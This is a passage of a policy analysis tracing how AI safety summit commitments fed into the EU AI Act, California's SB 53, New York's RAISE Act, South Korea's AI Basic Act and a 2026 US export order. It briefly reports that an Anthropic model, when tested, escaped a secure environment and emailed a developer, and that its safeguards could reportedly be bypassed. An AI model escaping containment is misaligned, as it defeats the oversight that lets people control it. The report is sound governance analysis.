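| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a member | Leads it | Secondary to development |

Only the summits and the UN Dialogue bring the United States and China together, and neither gives severe risks much official time. China participates in the Report, which the United States does not back, and the Network includes the United States but not China. At Bletchley, by contrast, both countries agreed to a text that warned of catastrophic harm.

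American and Chinese officials have also discussed AI risk directly, in talks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026, participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems. They suggested cooperation on responding to incidents with open-weight models, which neither government can recall once people have downloaded them, and on reporting on risks to the financial system. These are the kind of narrow, practical subjects that Helberg said his government might accept, but he was talking about cooperation with partners, and the administration regards China as a rival.

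## Did binding rules grow out of the summits' work?

Binding rules grew partly out of the summits' work. The European Union's experts used the Report when they chose which AI risks to cover, and named the Network in the text they wrote. California turned much of what companies promised in Seoul into law, though its legislators had other examples to copy. South Korea gave its safety institute a basis in law. But all of these laws also had origins outside the summits, and when the American government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026, it made no visible use of the summits' work.

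| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties for the largest models | Evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | Close to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident | Find and reduce risks over the model's life, prepare for incidents, report to the ministry |
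| Computation used in training | Above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶, with most duties only for developers earning over $500 million a year | As in California | At least 10²⁶, plus other criteria |
| Highest penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 |
| Status in December 2026 | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines |

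Similar wording alone doesn't show that a law came from the summits, because drafters in Brussels, Sacramento and Seoul worked from the same few documents, some of which predate the Bletchley summit.

### The European Union

The AI Act was under way before the Bletchley summit, though the summit came early enough to affect its wording. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and by June 2023 the European Parliament wanted it to cover what were then called foundation models. Negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose models that December, a month after the summit.

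Wording from the Bletchley Declaration apparently reached the EU AI Act. In recital 110, which explains the rules for the most capable models, the lawmakers credit "international approaches" with drawing attention to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration contains that exact phrase. The Act also counts a model's capabilities as high-impact if they "match or exceed" those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which is very close to the Bletchley threshold for frontier AI. A recital creates no duties, and the Parliament had wanted to regulate these models before the summit met, but the shared wording is unusually direct evidence that a summit text made its way into a binding law.

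The Act's duties are broad, so thirteen independent experts spent about eleven months turning them into a more detailed Code of Practice. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary way to show compliance that "does not impose obligations". The binding rules are therefore those in the Act. A company can ignore the code and prove compliance another way, but Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, expects regulators to scrutinize such companies more closely.

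The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) follows the Seoul commitments closely. Under it, a company writes a safety framework, sets tiers of risk, plans safeguards for each tier and gives named parts of the organisation responsibility for them. The company also agrees to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it has found the risks acceptable, which is the hardest of the Seoul promises.

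In several places the chapter is stricter than the Seoul text:

- Risk tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached.
- A company that changes its framework must record how and why.
- It must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.
- It normally cannot hold up outside testers' findings for more than 30 business days. SaferAI had found no company that promised evaluators this kind of freedom.

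However, the chapter calls for less to be published than the Seoul commitments did. The Seoul signatories promised a public framework. Under the code, companies give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, but publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral, which never published a framework after Seoul, has signed the code and could perhaps satisfy the AI Office without publishing anything.

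The AI Office also cannot veto a model before its release. Companies must submit their risk report on a new model by the time they put it on the market, and the office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days to send the full version.

### What the code's authors said they used

In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts explained that they had chosen risks partly by checking whether major international documents recognised them. Their four examples were the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the interim edition of the Report, and papers from the United Nations and the OECD. They also planned to take account of standards from safety institutes. The draft is the best documented case anywhere of the Report being used to write binding rules, although the Report was one of several sources.

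Where it sets out the risks, the final version has no such list and refers only generally to "international approaches". It names four risks that every company must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The second draft had also included large-scale illegal discrimination. Dropping it brought the list closer to the Bletchley agenda. The Report also moved closer to that agenda when its scope narrowed seven months later.

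The final code refers to the Network by its old name. Companies must consider information about risks from bodies "such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes", but only if the AI Office has endorsed the body for this purpose. The Network could therefore have a role in European regulation, but a limited one, since it now publishes mostly on how to run tests.

Some of the same people worked on both projects. Bengio led the code's group on technical safeguards while he chaired the Report. The vice-chairs included Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the Report's early editions, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped set up the British institute. The channel view predicts this overlap, since it holds that people carry expertise from informal bodies into binding rules. But Bengio was one of the best-known researchers in the field before any summit, and the AI Office might well have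 picked him anyway.

The companies' own documents could also explain much of the content. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matches a draft of the safety chapter to existing frameworks and test reports from more than a dozen companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the experts could have written this part of the code without the summit. Seoul spread the practice from three companies to twelve, which made it easier to present as an industry norm. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices".

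### Enforcement in Europe

The duties applied to new models from 2 August 2025, but the AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce a risk and impose fines.

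Just before that date, on 27 July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus entered into force and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI. FEDIL (2026), a Luxembourg business federation, warned its members not to read this as a general slowdown, because the AI Office's powers took effect on time. The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of certain AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

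Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The number of models adds to the workload. Prović reports that the code's drafters had 5 to 15 companies in mind, but the 10²⁵ threshold already covered about 33 models in July 2025. She also warns that the office will need political backing to resist pressure from Washington.

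### From the Seoul text into California law

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first American state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Its central duty puts the main Seoul promise into law. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework.

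The table compares that duty in the two texts. "Kept" means the content is also in the second text, whether or not the legislators took it from Seoul.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish one before the Paris summit | Publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Kept, now enforceable |
| Thresholds | Say when a severe risk becomes intolerable | Describe thresholds for spotting models that could pose a catastrophic risk | Kept, without a limit on acceptable risk |
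| Safeguards | Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds | Describe how the company applies them | Kept in a looser form |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if nothing can bring the risk below the threshold | Describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy | Promise dropped |
| Theft | Secure unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Describe how the company secures them | Kept |
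| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources | Describe internal governance | Kept |
| Outside checks | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | Describe any use of third parties to assess risk | Kept, still with no duty to use them |
| Changes | Explain them publicly | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Kept, now enforceable |
| Government | Share more detail with the home government | Report serious incidents and send summaries of risks from internal use | Kept, now enforceable by the state |
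| Breach | No penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Added |

The biggest omission from SB 53 is the Seoul promise to stop if a model is too dangerous. The law regulates what companies disclose and whether they keep their word, but it sets no limit of its own on how dangerous a model may be. A developer could publish a framework, find that its model is extremely dangerous, explain how it weighed the danger and release the model anyway, without necessarily breaking the law.

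However, the legislators defined catastrophic risk, which the Seoul text did not. Under their definition, a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through specified routes such as help with making weapons. The Act also covers models that a company uses only internally. The rule on changes is useful too, because Zhu found that 30% of the changes to companies' frameworks are not indicated at all in the companies' own accounts.

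The duty to follow their own frameworks gives companies a legal reason to keep those frameworks vague, because vague promises are harder to break. SaferAI had found most frameworks vague even before the Act took effect. The $1 million fine is also small, at about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that the full duties cover.

### Where SB 53 came from

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. It would have made developers write and follow a safety protocol. Newsom vetoed it that September and asked a group of experts for advice. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener then built SB 53 around the experts' report, which emphasised transparency. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode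 and the Secure AI Project (California Legislature, 2025).

In the Act's findings, the legislators noted that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some did not report enough. They did not credit the Seoul commitments for this practice. They also warned of catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", which closely match two of the Report's three risk categories. The third is systemic risks, such as mass job losses. The legislators had probably picked up the Report's vocabulary by then, perhaps through the experts.

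The Seoul commitments may have helped SB 53 pass, even though they didn't inspire it, because it is easier to require something that companies already claim to do. In 2024, much of the industry fiercely opposed SB 1047. A year later, far more companies had safety frameworks, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But SB 53 was also much milder. It dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down and its provision for suing them over catastrophic harm. These changes may explain Newsom's signature better than the Seoul commitments do.

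The federal government has tried to override state laws like this one. A 2025 budget bill included a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order on national AI policy that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court (Baker Botts, *President Trump Signs Executive Order*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Axios' *AI+ Government* found that the order's effect would depend on the courts, and that state lawmakers of both parties meant to keep legislating.

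### New York and South Korea

New York came closer than California to writing the companies' promise to stop into law. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought it close to California's SB 53. The final law requires developers to publish their safety protocols and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

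Its main model is therefore California, and any influence from the Seoul commitments is indirect. The fate of the ban suggests why the summits' strongest promise has been hard to turn into American law. Companies had accepted it as a voluntary pledge that let each of them decide which risks were intolerable, but under a statute a prosecutor or judge would decide.

South Korea offers the strongest evidence that the summits led to legislation. The government announced plans for a safety institute at the Seoul summit and opened it in November 2024, and the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act a month later. The Act gives the institute a basis in statute, which makes it harder for a later government to close or rename it. The British and American institutes have no comparable protection.

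The rest of the Act owes less to the summits. Members of the Assembly had been proposing AI laws since 2020, and a committee had approved a merged version in February 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The maximum fine would hardly matter to a frontier developer, so the pressure to comply would have to come from a corrective order or the embarrassment of breaking the law.

### The order of 12 June 2026

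The toughest American constraint on a frontier model had a different origin. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and about a week later it said the model was too good at finding security flaws for general release. *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's tests, the model had found flaws in every operating system and browser. When testers asked it to try to escape from a secure environment, it did so and emailed one of its developers to tell him. Anthropic gave the model to about 20 organisations, later 150, so they could repair their own systems.

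On 9 June the company released two successors, Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 normally passed dangerous requests to a weaker model. Three days later the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no easy way to tell who was a foreign national, so it withdrew the models from everyone until 1 July.

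This was a fully binding constraint, based on export-control powers, which American governments had used on weapons and sensitive technology for decades. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that another company had apparently tipped off the department that foreign adversaries could get around the models' safeguards. It adds that the order came before the classified testing process under Executive Order 14409 could have existed.

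CAISI belongs to the same department as the bureau that issued the order, and it already had a testing agreement with Anthropic. But neither Forrest nor the Brennan Center mentions a CAISI test of the alleged loophole. Forrest cites news reports that the federal government had also found a way around the safeguards, so CAISI's testers may have been involved. From the public evidence, though, the department seems to have acted on another company's warning without using its own testing centre.

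That is a serious problem for the channel view, which predicts that a government with a sudden reason to act will turn to the institution it has kept. A test could have shown whether the loophole was serious, and perhaps led to a narrower order. Danger may not have been the main motive, however. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was pursuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of AI. The administration's allies denied this. If Transformer was right, testing capacity would have made no difference.

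### Is it a licensing system?

Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

Writing for the Center for American Progress in August, Adam Conner argued that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. He also argued that the export controls on Anthropic served as a threat to everyone else. He accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objected to the secrecy and the lack of any statute or appeal.

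People with quite different politics agree with much of this. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, calls the June policy a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes it as another example of the administration's usual reliance on broad executive discretion. Axios' *AI+ Government* wrote of a "shadow AI policy" whose rules are never spelled out.

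By October, Conner had turned to questions that outsiders could not answer, such as which models the unpublished framework covers and who has access to it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had gone to court a month earlier to obtain the document, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

"Licensing" describes the practical effect better than the legal position. Under a real licensing system, releasing a model without permission is illegal, and a refused applicant can usually appeal. An American developer may still release a model without asking, but it risks the government finding another power to use against it. There are also only two examples, an order and a request, both from June 2026, though OpenAI's behaviour suggests they were enough to convince it that the risk is real.

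None of this required the Report, the Network or the Seoul commitments. Conner cites the 2026 edition of the Report only to explain the risks of frontier AI. He points to two bills in Congress, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at proper rules.

### What came before the summits

Much of what the summits are known for already existed or was under way when delegates arrived at Bletchley on 1 November 2023.

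| Date | Instrument | What it already included |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | EU AI Act proposal | Legal duties and fines, though not yet for general-purpose models |
| April 2023 | British taskforce on foundation models | £100 million and a team that later became the safety institute |
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Promises by seven companies to test models before release and protect "unreleased model weights" |
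| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability levels, matching safeguards and a pause |
| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | Risk assessment over a model's life and public reporting |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden's AI executive order | A duty to report safety tests for models above 10²⁶ operations |

Several features of the later laws come from this list. The phrase about model weights appears in the White House commitments, then in the Seoul text, then in SB 53. The 10²⁶ threshold in California, New York and South Korea first appeared in Biden's order. President Trump cancelled that order within hours of returning to office (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). California therefore took its threshold from a federal rule that no longer existed. Even the Seoul commitments look like a general version of the policy Anthropic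 had published eight months earlier.

The dates make the case look slightly stronger than it is, because some of the work that came before the summits may have been written with them in mind. Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, so companies and governments were already preparing for it when they produced the later items on the list. The British government also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the meeting.

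### Which rules would probably exist anyway?

The EU would almost certainly have adopted its duties for general-purpose models without the summits. The Parliament had wanted such duties before Bletchley, and the Act calls for codes of practice. Without the summits, the code would probably still require safety frameworks, because the leading companies had them. It might have had a different list of risks and weaker language on halting a release, and the experts might have needed more time to write it. They took eleven months, which is quick for rules this detailed, and Prović notes that the usual European standards bodies can take years. Existing material from the Report and a dozen companies plausibly helped them work faster, although they also had to meet the Act's deadline.

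Without the summits, SB 53 would probably still exist in some form, since its predecessor came before Seoul. Newsom gave a domestic reason for signing it, the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. The RAISE Act came out of the same domestic politics. South Korea would very likely still have passed an AI law, but the part on its safety institute is the hardest to imagine without the summits.

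The June order would exist even without the summits, because the alarm over Mythos came from what one company's model could do and the legal power was decades old. If the instruments made binding rules much more likely, the effect should have been strongest in Britain, which founded the summit series, has the best-funded institute and hosts the Report's secretariat. But Britain has still not passed the frontier AI law that its ministers promised.

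The summits mostly helped governments that had already decided to legislate, by providing wording, a recognised list of risks, experienced people and more companies with safety frameworks. This supports a modest version of the channel view, in which existing institutions make rules somewhat quicker to write and easier to pass. The stronger version would require a case where the summits' work persuaded an unwilling government to legislate, or let a government impose a limit it otherwise could not have. The closest example is South Korea's institute, a testing body with no power to stop a model's release.

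### No international limit

The summits have produced no binding international limit on frontier AI. No treaty caps what developers may build, sets a capability at which they must stop, or obliges a country to withhold a model that another country's testers have found dangerous. The governments that promised in Seoul to identify thresholds for severe risk did not agree on any at later summits.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, began work on a binding AI convention before the Bletchley summit and opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not limit model capabilities. The EU's AI Act reaches further in practice, since it binds any company that sells a general-purpose model in any of the EU's 27 countries. The EU could impose such rules because it already had a parliament, a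 court and a market that companies want to enter, all of which the summit series lacks.
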